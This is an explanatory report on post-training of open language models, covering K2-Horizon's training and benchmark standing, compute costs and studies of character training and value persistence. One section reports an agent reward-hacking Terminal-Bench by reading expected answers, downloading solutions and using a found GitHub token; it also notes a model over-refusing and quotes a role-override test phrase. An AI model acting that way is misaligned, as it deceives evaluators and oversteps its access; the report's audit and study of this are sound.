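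They also tried rejection fine-tuning, much as Nous Research had for Hermes 4, but trained the model on its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first than with reinforcement learning, but then stopped improving, while the model trained with reinforcement learning continued to improve. The earlier example of two correct answers in eight shows why. Suppose a false step appears in one of the two correct answers and in four of the six wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the correct answers, so it learns the false step along with the rest. Under GRPO, the step gets one advantage of +1.73 and four of −0.58, about −0.6 in total, so the model learns to avoid it.

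This is convincing evidence that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the base model practically never does. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens in ordinary training, because the world was designed so that shortcuts would exist and help. Abdulsalam and colleagues did get a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model found short solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. But the success also depended on pretraining. When they changed how the pretraining examples organized the basic rules, the strategies the model later used changed too.

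Differences in training length may partly explain the disagreement with Yue and colleagues. In the letter world, the shortcuts only began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and took over after about 12,500. A group that stopped early would have seen a model getting better at what it already did, and might have concluded that nothing else was possible. Small groups usually stop early because they run out of money.

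For someone who just wants a useful assistant, the question matters less than the debate suggests, because they ask once and read one answer. A model that answers correctly half the time is far more useful to them than one that does so once in 1,000 attempts.

### Which kind of reproduction

Nobody outside DeepSeek can rerun R1's training exactly. Outsiders could rerun Ai2's recipes, but the evidence from reruns is limited because Ai2 repeated its reinforcement learning run itself and Google's rerun covered only pretraining. It would be useful for a university to rerun RL-Zero from the published files and report how the results differ from the original.

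Outside groups have matched R1's scores using other data. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero matched DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results on a 32-billion-parameter model within a few months. By the end of 2025, Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as DeepSeek had reported for the full R1, with about a twentieth as many parameters. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, it also outscored the Qwen 32B model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, by 78.1% to 56.3% on the 2025 AIME and 83.3% to 79.5% in code. The imitation model kept a small lead on science questions and general knowledge. Because some of these margins are large and Ai2's data is open to inspection, I think the doubts about Qwen no longer undermine the basic claim that outside groups can make reinforcement learning work for reasoning.

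Outside groups haven't shown that they can train reasoning models as well without relying on other developers' models. Olmo 3.1 Think and INTELLECT-3 were both trained to imitate other models' traces before reinforcement learning, and DR Tulu 2 started from a model that Alibaba had already trained. The runs that went straight from a base model to reinforcement learning scored around 50% on the 2024 AIME, about 30 points lower. A group that wants strong reasoning today will probably get some of it from a larger developer's models, and should expect to have to check what other traits its own model has picked up from them.

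The claim fails most clearly if it means that outside groups have matched the frontier. DR Tulu 2 came within three points of GPT-5, which was 16 months old by then, but was more than 18 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol.

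## How far behind the frontier are fully open models, and what does catching up cost?

K2-Horizon is a better guide to how far fully open models trail in general than DR Tulu 2, which is a small model built for one job. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest Apertus, and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi released it along with five smaller models on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

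At first the release was less open than IFM claimed. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, described the training data as part of the release. A day later, the German site KIberblick pointed out in *K2 Horizon: sechs Modelle unter Apache 2.0* (2026) that the promised data was still missing.

The pretraining data has since appeared. In the K2-Horizon report of November, Liu and colleagues list 21.6 terabytes of it, along with 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs. For midtraining and post-training, they published the software that generated the data, but not the data itself. Another group can run that software to get similar examples but, unlike with Olmo 3, can't search the actual examples that taught the model how to discuss immigration. Some of the reinforcement learning problems came from outside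 vendors. K2-Horizon is therefore less open than Olmo 3 in the stages where a group would most want to look for values.

### Five experts in one model

The 375-billion-parameter flagship and the three smallest models, with 7 billion, 3.7 billion and 0.9 billion parameters, went through reinforcement learning. The other two models, with 32 billion and 36 billion, went straight from midtraining to supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

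For the flagship, IFM trained five separate copies of the model, each on one kind of work:

| Expert | Training tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Questions that take several searches of the web or Wikipedia | A judge model that compares the answer with the correct one |
| Tool use | Personal assistant and business software tasks, some with a simulated user | Programs that check the resulting database, plus a judge |
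| Knowledge work | 5,600 tasks that end in a finished file | A judge that inspects the file |
| Reasoning | 7,500 hard problems, mainly in mathematics, science and coding | Programs, with a judge for some answers |
| Instruction following | 15,000 prompts, half of them about facts and when to admit ignorance | Programs or a judge, depending on the prompt |

Separate experts let different teams work on different clusters, each with its own settings. IFM then merged the five experts into one model in a few minutes. For most of the weights, if only one expert changed a weight, the merged model keeps the whole change, and if several did, it uses the average of their changes. Averaging over all five would have shrunk a lone expert's change to a fifth of its size. The merged model kept most of what the experts had learned and beat them on some tests. On BrowseComp, a web research test, the base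 model scored 59.2, the search expert 62.5 and the merged model 68.1. In principle, a community could train an expert on its own charter and merge it the same way, though IFM didn't try anything like that.

The closest thing to a value in this training is the rule for admitting ignorance. On a question with a known answer, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" 0.25. On a question that the model was supposed to decline, "I don't know" earned 1 and any attempt earned 0. Let $q$ be the chance that a question is of the answerable kind, and $p$ the model's chance of getting it right if it is. Attempting an answer then earns $qp$ on average, while declining earns $0.25q + (1-q)$, so an attempt pays only if

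$$p > 0.25 + \frac{1-q}{q}$$

If $q$ is 0.9, the model should answer once it is about 36% sure. If $q$ is 0.5, it should always decline. A developer could lower the 0.25 to make the model answer more readily.

The released K2-Horizon model is cautious. Its results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, work out to 23 right answers and about 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, with most of the others declined. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna would get about 43 right and 53 wrong. But reinforcement learning produced only part of K2-Horizon's caution. When the model didn't know an answer, the rate at which it avoided inventing one rose from 15.1% to 34.9% by the end of the merge, and then to 74.7% after SFT.

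SFT also helped more than reinforcement learning on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. Reinforcement learning and merging raised the flagship's score from 37.8% to 46.1%, even though none of the experts had trained on terminal tasks. SFT on examples written mainly by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 then raised it to 70.2%.

Liu and colleagues traced some of the reasons. When the terminal stopped responding, the earlier model often sent one interrupt command after another. It got stuck this way in 12.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 11.6% afterwards, but in fewer than 1% after SFT, whose examples showed an agent waiting instead. The model also learned the response format that the test software requires, and rejected responses fell from 3.26 per attempt to 0.11. Part of the 24-point gain therefore comes from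 learning this test's interface.

The flagship's post-training took 13.3 days, with 8.6 for SFT and 4.7 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was slow for the amount of text involved. The tool-use expert processed roughly 3 billion tokens over its 100 steps, compared with 330 billion in SFT.

### Passing a test without doing the task

An agent can also pass a Terminal-Bench task by finding the answer instead of working it out. Liu and colleagues ran K2-Horizon on each task eight times, which gave 712 attempts and 500 passes, and had GPT-5.6 Sol review the passes for reward hacking. It flagged 24 passes on ten tasks. In eight of them the agent had read the expected answer in the task's own setup files, and in four it had downloaded the benchmark's solution from the internet. Counting all 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. The lower figure isn't comparable with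 other models' scores, because the audit covered only K2-Horizon.

In one of these attempts, the agent accidentally deleted the log it was supposed to recover. It then found a GitHub access token on the machine, used it to look for the task's solution, and wrote "Jackpot!" when it succeeded. IFM had made a related mistake during training by putting a GitHub token in the sandboxes, which for a while gave agents access to private repositories containing solutions to their tasks. Training may have rewarded some agents for searching there, a possibility worth checking in the public checkpoints.

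The audit barely changes K2-Horizon's position. It matters more as a warning to groups with less time to read transcripts, because they could easily miss 24 passes out of 500.

### The gap on one version of one index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. It replaces the benchmarks as models improve, which makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. At the end of April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 60 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, scored 52. In June, when the index moved to version 4.1, they scored 55 and 44, so the gap grew from 8 points to 11 although neither model had changed.

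K2-Horizon's own scores need to be compared with the same care. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gave it an index score of 31, well above the median of 18 for large open-weight models. By late November, the index was at version 5.0.1 and included several new or harder tests. Comparing that 31 with a rival's score from June would make K2-Horizon look far worse than it is.

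For a fair comparison, all the scores should come from one version of the index. Liu and colleagues report results for the nine tests in version 4.1.1. According to IFM's model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the rivals' scores come from Artificial Analysis where it had published them and from IFM's own tests otherwise. The last column below averages the nine scores with equal weight, so it won't exactly match the official index.

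| Model | Release | Parameters (active), billions | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ³-Banking (customer service) | Humanity's Last Exam | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | Mostly open | 375 (23) | 70.2 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 49.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Partly open | 550 (55) | 53.9 | 14.2 | 28.4 | 41.9 |
| Inkling | Open-weight | 975 (41) | 55.1 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 44.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open-weight | 428 (23) | 65.2 | 15.3 | 39.0 | 48.3 |
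| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 753 (40) | 77.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open-weight | 27 (27) | 79.8 | 48.0 | 33.9 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | – | 80.9 | 31.1 | 39.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | – | 80.5 | 37.3 | 41.3 | 55.8 |

K2-Horizon scores slightly higher than MiniMax M3 and about five points lower than GLM-5.2. In June, MiniMax M3 had an official score of 44. The best available closed model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, had 56, and the withdrawn Claude Fable 5 had 60. According to Artificial Analysis, the change from version 4.1 to 4.1.1 raised scores by at most 2.7 points, so K2-Horizon probably belongs in the mid-to-high forties on that scale, about ten points behind Claude Opus 4.8.

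NVIDIA, which makes Nemotron 3 Ultra, releases many datasets and the NeMo RL framework as well as model weights. K2-Horizon beat Nemotron 3 Ultra on all 17 measures for which both have a score, with less than half as many active parameters. But IFM used three of NVIDIA's public datasets to train K2-Horizon's instruction-following expert. A company's partly open recipe can therefore be very useful to outsiders even when its model is not the best one to start from.

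IFM's report compares the 27-billion-parameter Qwen only with the 32-billion version of K2-Horizon, which scored 62.6 on Terminal-Bench. But Qwen beats the 375-billion flagship on most of the eight tests they share, averaging 52.8 to the flagship's 50.0. A group choosing a model to retrain could therefore get better results from Qwen, which is about a fourteenth of the flagship's size, if it doesn't mind that Alibaba keeps the training data secret.

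At the smallest sizes, K2-Horizon does better. Its 7-billion-parameter model solved 72.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while Qwen3.5 9B solved 50.8%. The two models are about the same size, because IFM's count leaves out the parameters that convert text to and from numbers, and its model has 9 billion with those included. The Qwen model is also from an older generation than the 27-billion-parameter one. Even so, a group that can only afford to run a small model doesn't seem to give up much by choosing a fully open one.

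### From points to months

On the April 2026 version of the index, the best closed model's score had risen from 35 to 60 in about a year, or about two points a month. The best open-weight model was six points behind, or about three months of progress at that rate. A speaker from Artificial Analysis, in a talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, estimated that open-weight models had lagged by roughly three to nine months since mid-2023.

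Fully open models trail open-weight models, which themselves trail closed ones. In September, K2-Horizon scored close to MiniMax M3, which had shared the open-weight lead in June with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model had been on the index since at least the end of April, so K2-Horizon was about three or four months behind the open-weight frontier. Adding the lag between open-weight and closed models puts K2-Horizon between six months and a year behind the best closed models. This total is rough because the two estimates rest on different tests and periods.

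Terminal-Bench results, at least, support a lag of more than four months. GPT-5.5, available by the end of April, passed 78.2% of attempts in IFM's own run, eight points more than K2-Horizon did in September, and used less than half as many turns.

Fully open models probably lagged further behind open-weight models in 2025. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on IFM's previous model, called it the strongest fully open model in December and said it approached Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had released in April. Ai2 similarly compared Olmo 3 to a smaller Qwen 3 model, also from April. That was a lag of at least seven months. K2-Horizon may have halved it, but K2-Horizon is one release from a well-funded institute, and the next fully open model could easily fall further behind.

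A newer test suggests a wider gap at the very top. IFM built MathErrataBench from 200 mathematics preprints whose authors had later corrected them, and asked models to find the problems:

| Model | Release | Problems found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 51.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 48.8 |
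| K2-Horizon | Mostly open | 35.7 |

GPT-6 Astra listed about 15 problems per paper, while most other models listed between two and seven. The scoring didn't penalize false alarms, so some of its lead comes from reporting more problems. Without GPT-6 Astra, the best open-weight model would be less than three points behind the best closed one, so the gap depends a lot on whether one exceptional model counts as the frontier. GPT-6 Astra already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second on its index in November.

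### What the computing costs

Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs. If all of them had been busy throughout, the run would have used about 221,000 GPU-hours (9 × 24 × 1,024) and cost roughly $442,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The real figure is probably lower, because most of the stages used far fewer GPUs, such as the 224 in the first reinforcement learning run. Here are the same sums for that run and others described earlier, again at $2 per GPU-hour:

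| Run | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, charter stage | 256 | $512 |
| Hermes 3 405B, SFT | 2,086 | $4,172 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, first reinforcement learning run | 26,880 | $53,760 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, extension of that run | 112,896 | $225,792 |
| INTELLECT-3, SFT and reinforcement learning | About 740,000 | About $1.5 million |
| Olmo 3 32B, base model | Up to 1.16 million | Up to $2.3 million |

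The charter stage cost about a four-hundredth as much as the Olmo extension, though the two had different aims.

The Olmo runs also give a rough idea of how fast the cost of improvement rises. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar instructions, the first run added 13.2 points at about $4,000 per point, and the extension added 20.5 at about $11,000 per point. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics test, the cost per point rose proportionally less, from about $30,000 to about $40,000, although a gain of two or three points on that test could be luck.

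The cost of training K2-Horizon can be estimated roughly from its size and the amount of training data. Training a model takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The flagship has 23.6 billion active parameters, excluding embeddings, and saw about 17 trillion tokens before post-training, which gives $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If each GPU performs $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, about 30% of its theoretical maximum, the run would need about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or $4.5 million at about $2 per GPU-hour. SFT on 330 billion tokens would add 43,000 GPU-hours, or about $86,000.

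These are minimum figures. The formula ignores the extra work of comparing tokens across long sequences, which reached 512,000 tokens in SFT. It also leaves out the training that IFM threw away after the loss jumped, and the cost of generating about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The formula doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where GPUs spend much of their time generating answers or waiting for tools. Elapsed time is a better guide for that stage. Every 1,000 GPUs in use for the full 4.7 days would cost about $226,000.

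The large laboratories don't normally publish what they spend on reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't say how many times larger their runs are. Leaked figures are unreliable. Willison quotes a CNBC report that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, cost $4.6 million to train, but the figure came from one unnamed source and CNBC couldn't verify it. If it is right, a strong open-weight model and a strong fully open one cost about the same to train, and the high cost of catching up doesn't come from publishing the data.

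Groups trying to catch up face engineering obstacles as well as the price of GPUs. IFM's first reinforcement learning system could handle only about 1,024 attempts at once because the CPUs coordinating them couldn't keep up, which left GPUs idle. Creating sandboxes on Amazon's cloud was another bottleneck. Engineers had to rebuild much of the system to fix these problems. Now that IFM has published RL360, other groups can skip some of that work, which may save them more than a discount on GPUs would.

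### When a lag of months matters

A lag of six months or a year hardly matters for explaining a contested question. The best closed models of late 2025 could already set out the main arguments about immigration fairly, and doing so doesn't require the ability to repair databases. It matters more whether the training in a group's values worked. The group could reasonably choose K2-Horizon or Olmo because it can inspect much of their training data.

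The lag matters more when the model works as an agent. An agent that fails three in ten terminal tasks needs someone to check its work, and a community with few technical staff may have no one to do it. K2-Horizon also took 24.9 turns per Terminal-Bench attempt, compared with an average of 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so its users wait longer for a less reliable result. The gap can also rule a model out for research. On CritPt, a set of frontier physics problems, K2-Horizon solved 8.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 20.6%.

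A group that wants both its own values and strong performance can accept less openness. Nous Research trained Arete from Qwen3.8-27B, the open-weight model that outscores K2-Horizon's flagship on most shared tests, using about 52.8 million tokens. By the formula above, one pass over that many tokens takes about eight GPU-hours, or $16, not counting the work of writing the data and testing the result. Almost any organization could therefore retrain a near-frontier open-weight model. But it could not trace the opinions that Alibaba's training left in the model, so accepting K2-Horizon's lag makes the most sense for a community that has to show where its model's values came from, as a court or a public school might.

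## Does a written set of values take hold and last?

Almost any group can afford to try retraining an open-weight model, but it also has to find out whether the new values took hold. Success at training a model to reason is little evidence of this. A program can check the answer to an equation, but values are harder to check because a model that has learned to write warmly about compassion may still give the same advice as before. Even if the advice does change, later training can reverse the change.

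### Open Character Training

Companies such as Anthropic use character training to shape an assistant's personality and apparent values, but they haven't published the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which their makers had already post-trained.

The process starts with a constitution of about ten sentences in the first person. The team wrote 11 constitutions for characters that range from sarcastic and poetic to deliberately malicious. The "flourishing" constitution, which describes a candid assistant that puts the good of humanity first, is the closest to a community's charter.

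The team then trains the character into the student model with direct preference optimization (DPO). A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, gets the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO treats the larger model's answer as chosen and the student's as rejected. Some of the prompts come from a general dataset, and for the rest, the team wrote several by hand for each sentence of the constitution and had a Llama model generate more like them. As with Ai2's Qwen pairs, the two answers also differ in knowledge and fluency, so the student may learn other things from them besides the character.

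In the last stage, the student trains on its own reflections. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these 12,000 transcripts is meant to fill in details that the ten sentences of written values leave out. For instance, a Llama model with the "nonchalant" character wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

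Both stages train low-rank adapters (LoRA) of rank 64. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,\qquad r=64,\ \alpha=128$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter has 524,288 numbers to train, about 3% of the 16.8 million in $W$. The team merged the adapters from the two stages and published them with the training data.

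### Testing a character

A model's description of its own character is poor evidence, so Maiya and colleagues measured what they call revealed preferences. They told the model to pick one of two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and to adopt it without saying which it had picked. A judge model then guessed the trait from the model's answer to an ordinary user's prompt. From 25,000 answers, they calculated a rating for each of about 150 traits, using the Elo system from chess.

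Before training, the three models ranked the traits quite differently, with an average correlation of 0.44 between their rankings. After training on the "loving" constitution, the correlation was 0.87. The models also moved away from opposite traits, such as arrogance, although the constitutions described only the behavior the team wanted.

The team also tried to break the characters with instructions such as "ignore any role-play and answer naturally", and trained a classifier to recognize the 11 characters from the text. Models that had the character only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models stayed in character more often. This is a problem for Nous Research's approach, because a user may be able to override values that exist only in the system prompt by adding one sentence.

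In a harder test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model took over when the user asked for more. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the training on reflections, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen, so this training seems to help the character last a lot better.

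These tests mostly measure a model's manner rather than the content of its answers. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama and its caring, casual and poetic versions all refuse, each in its own voice. Maiya and colleagues describe the method as changing manner more than content. A community that dislikes a model's tone could use the method as it is, but one that wants different advice needs other evidence that it works. GLM 4.5 Air was also both the teacher and the judge of revealed preferences, and the team acknowledges that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

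The team reports little or no loss of general ability except with the malicious character, which is roughly right for most of the benchmarks. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the "flourishing" constitution and to 47.4 with the "loving" one.

### On-policy constitutional distillation

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested decisions instead. They wanted AI agents to be cautious with their own money and computing resources, on the theory that a cautious agent with bad goals would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on a rebellion. Caution is a convenient trait to study because one can specify exactly how much of it the model should have. They gave an agent's gain of $x$ dollars the value $u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$. A coin flip for $100 is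 then worth the same as a certain payment of

$$-100\,\ln\big(0.5\,e^{-1}+0.5\big)\approx \$38$$

The agent should therefore prefer a guaranteed $40 to the coin flip but choose the flip over a guaranteed $37, so an agent that refuses every gamble has learned the wrong preferences.

Their method uses one set of weights as both teacher and student. With the adapter switched on and no system prompt, the model writes an answer. With the adapter off and the constitution in the system prompt, the same weights calculate how likely they would have been to write each token. Each token $y_t$ then gets an advantage of

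$$A_t=\log \pi_T(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t})-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $c$ is the constitution, $x$ the prompt, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a word a probability of 30% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is ln 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the word more likely. If the figures are the other way round, the advantage is −0.69. The charter stage for the smaller Apertus model is similar, but there the frozen copy sees a judge's criticism instead of the charter.

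No larger model influences the student's values at this stage, and a single GPU can hold both teacher and student. However, the teacher can only interpret the constitution using what it has already learned. If its idea of loyalty or fairness comes from its original training data, the student will learn that idea too.

Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Gemma models on 960 open-ended situations, in areas such as personal finance and charity. Each run used rank-32 adapters and had 500 steps, with 128 answers per step. None of the training prompts used the format of the main test, which was a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities. The team compared 12 versions of the constitution. For each model, the table gives the percentage of answers with the intended degree of caution, before and after training on the version that did best on the menus. The menu column averages results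 across the three main sets of stakes.

| Model | Menu of gambles | Tool call | Splitting a budget | Accepting a good gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 → 53.7 | 72.9 → 97.1 | 9.4 → 75.0 | 100 → 96.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 → 39.3 | 57.1 → 100 | 10.9 → 85.9 | 100 → 98.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 → 85.5 | 32.9 → 90.0 | 18.8 → 56.2 | 100 → 59.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 → 90.5 | 35.7 → 100 | 7.8 → 0 | 100 → 0 |

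In the tool-call test, each model had to commit to a choice by calling a function, and all four showed the right degree of caution at least 90% of the time. The trait therefore carried over from prose to action. But every test item was a single choice, so the result doesn't show that an agent would stay cautious through a task with hundreds of steps. SFT on worked examples, a simpler form of training, brought Gemma-4-12B to 98.6% on the tool calls but left both Qwen models below 63%.

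The larger Gemma model did best on the menus, but its good average is misleading because it turned down every gamble in the last column, all of which it should have accepted. Its constitution described it as "risk-averse, not timid" and as never giving up a plainly good bet. The model had apparently learned to avoid risk in general without learning when a risk was worth taking.

The constitution's wording made a surprisingly large difference. On all four models, statements about what the model is ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control…"). With the simplest constitution, Gemma-4-31B averaged 83% on the menus with statements and 56% with procedures. Adding worked examples usually made results worse. The amount of training mattered most. The Gemma models hardly changed over about the first two million tokens and then improved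 sharply, so a group that ran a short trial could easily give up too soon.

Training also had an effect that nobody had targeted: all four models became more likely to choose a smaller reward sooner over a larger one later. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33% to an average of 72% across the 12 constitutions. Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model on an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral museum. Training on that character alone raised Qwen's rate to 53%, so about half of its increase may come from training on any constitution at all. The museum keeper caused no such rise on Gemma-4-31B, so the text about risk is probably responsible for that model's increase.

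### When a model's values are set

Both methods start with models that already have values from earlier training. The immigration experiments by Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SFT sets most of these values and that standard preference data barely changes them. SFT had this effect on all four base models they trained, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3.

The stances in the SFT data explain much of this. Among the examples that touched on the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, and each dataset moved the models toward its most common stance.

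To test preference training with better data, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised the Llama 3B model's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. The older PPO algorithm didn't change it, probably because PPO penalizes drifting from the SFT model. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because SFT had left those answers improbable. DPO can greatly strengthen a value that SFT has already introduced, but a group shouldn't rely on it to reverse one.

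Much larger models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with base versions given only SFT, testing them on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating at a programming task and real users' prompts. The SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones, which surprised the researchers. They don't claim this holds for other model families, and Olmo is a clear exception, since its refusals changed a lot during both DPO and reinforcement learning.

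Even if SFT sets a model's values, deleting the examples that teach unwanted values may not remove them. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly badly. A group would probably do better to write new answers that show the values it wants.

### Whether later reinforcement learning erodes values

A group that has trained its values into a model may still want to improve the model's mathematics or coding. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can do this without making the model less safe. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful or sensitive prompts, including 40 on polarizing subjects such as immigration. They report that RLVR improved reasoning and left the models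 as safe as before, or safer.

They also offer a theory. Suppose a model can take several paths $r$ to an answer to prompt $x$, and path $r$ succeeds with probability $g_x(r)$. The best policy under RLVR with a drift penalty of weight $\beta$ takes each path with probability

$$p^{*}(r\mid x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training. Take two equally likely paths that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, with $\beta$ set to 0.5. After training, the model takes the better path 69% of the time. If both paths are equally safe, safety doesn't change. If the better path is safe 90% of the time and the other only 50%, overall safety rises from 70% to about 78%, and if those two figures are swapped, it falls to about 62%. What happens to a value therefore depends on whether it tends to go along with success at the task.

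The theory is less reassuring for a group with its own charter. It treats every prompt separately, so training on mathematics leaves the ideal policy for a question about immigration unchanged. A real model uses the same weights for both, so a change made for one can affect the other. The theory also assumes a drift penalty, which many developers now leave out. Cho and colleagues' safety tests count harmful answers, so they wouldn't have counted it as a loss when the larger Apertus model began to refuse too much during reinforcement learning.

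Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, found a small loss of another kind, in how consistently a model plays a role described in its prompt. They trained copies of one model on grade-school mathematics, and the role-play score fell from 3.19 before training to 3.06 after RLVR. They suggest this happens because the reward depends only on the final answer, so training favors whichever style of reasoning most often gets it right, and the style of a role such as a kindergartener rarely does. SFT on the reference solutions lowered the score further than RLVR did, to 2.53.

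Adding a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt of each training problem fixed this. The score rose to 3.41, and the model's performance in mathematics varied less between personas. Because the personas came from a prompt, the experiment is better evidence about Nous's approach than about values trained into the weights. A group could still mix prompts about its charter into later training, which would give the model at least some incentive to keep following the charter.

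### The chain of thought and the answer

A reasoning model could follow a value specification in its answer without using it in the reasoning beforehand. OpenAI's deliberative alignment tries to prevent this by training a model to reason explicitly about a written specification. The safety training that open groups can most easily copy doesn't teach models to do this. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes the usual version, in which a verifier checks only the final response and gives a reward of 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse unnecessarily. A chain of thought that ignores the specification then gets the same reward as one that applies it carefully, as long as both lead to responses that pass.

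In the experiments on caution, Qwen3.5-9B seems to have learned the method in its constitution, while the larger Gemma-4-31B seems to have learned what the answers usually looked like. The constitutions told the models to write out the calculation before choosing. On the budget test, the median length of Qwen's answers grew from 371 tokens to 3,924, and its share of well-judged splits rose from 9.4% to 75%. Gemma answered without calculating, and none of its splits were right.

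Even so, the models wrote this reasoning in their visible answers. Dhoot and colleagues switched off the models' separate thinking mode during training and in nearly all the tests. A group could get closer to an open version of deliberative alignment by switching it on. The teacher model, with the constitution in its context, would then assess every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. Training would cost more because the outputs would be longer, and the group would still have to check that the reasoning affects the decision.

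### A model that gives family duty more weight

Suppose a community thinks chatbots are too quick to tell people to put themselves first. When a user asks whether to take a better-paid job abroad or stay near a father who can no longer live alone, the community wants a model that gives the father's needs more weight.

A community running a full recipe such as Olmo's should start by editing the SFT data. It could search the WildChat examples for questions about careers, marriage, money and aging parents, have a model with the community's constitution in its system prompt draft new answers, and ask members to correct them. The caution experiments used 960 situations, so about a thousand varied prompts seems a reasonable first attempt. The community would also need DPO pairs whose answers come from the same model, contain the same facts, are equally long, and differ only in how much weight they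 give to family. Without those, DPO on the standard pairs might weaken the change, as it did with Olmo's refusals.

If the community starts from a finished open-weight model, constitutional distillation is the better choice, and it should come last so that no later stage can undo it. The constitution should describe a character, in sentences such as "I believe that grown children owe care to parents who cared for them," and set limits, such as that nobody has to return to a family that harmed them. The training prompts should also include many cases in which duty should give way, because Gemma-4-31B went too far even though its constitution included a limit.

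Bhatia and colleagues' stance test would be a cheap first check, with 50 questions about family and five answers to each. But a classifier that reads the answers could mistake frequent mentions of duty for a change in advice. A better test would vary the stakes and record only the decision, ideally as a tool call that accepts or declines the job. The community could then fit a simple model to the results:

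$$P(\text{stay})=\sigma(a+w_f f-w_m m)$$

Here $f$ is the father's need for help on a scale from 0 to 10, $m$ is the extra pay in thousands of dollars, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The model switches from "stay" to "go" when the extra pay reaches $(a+w_f f)/w_m$. The table shows this switching point before training, assuming $a$ is 0, $w_f$ is 0.5 and $w_m$ is 0.1, and for three possible results of training.

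| Result | Father needs no help (0) | Some help (2) | A lot of help (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $0 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
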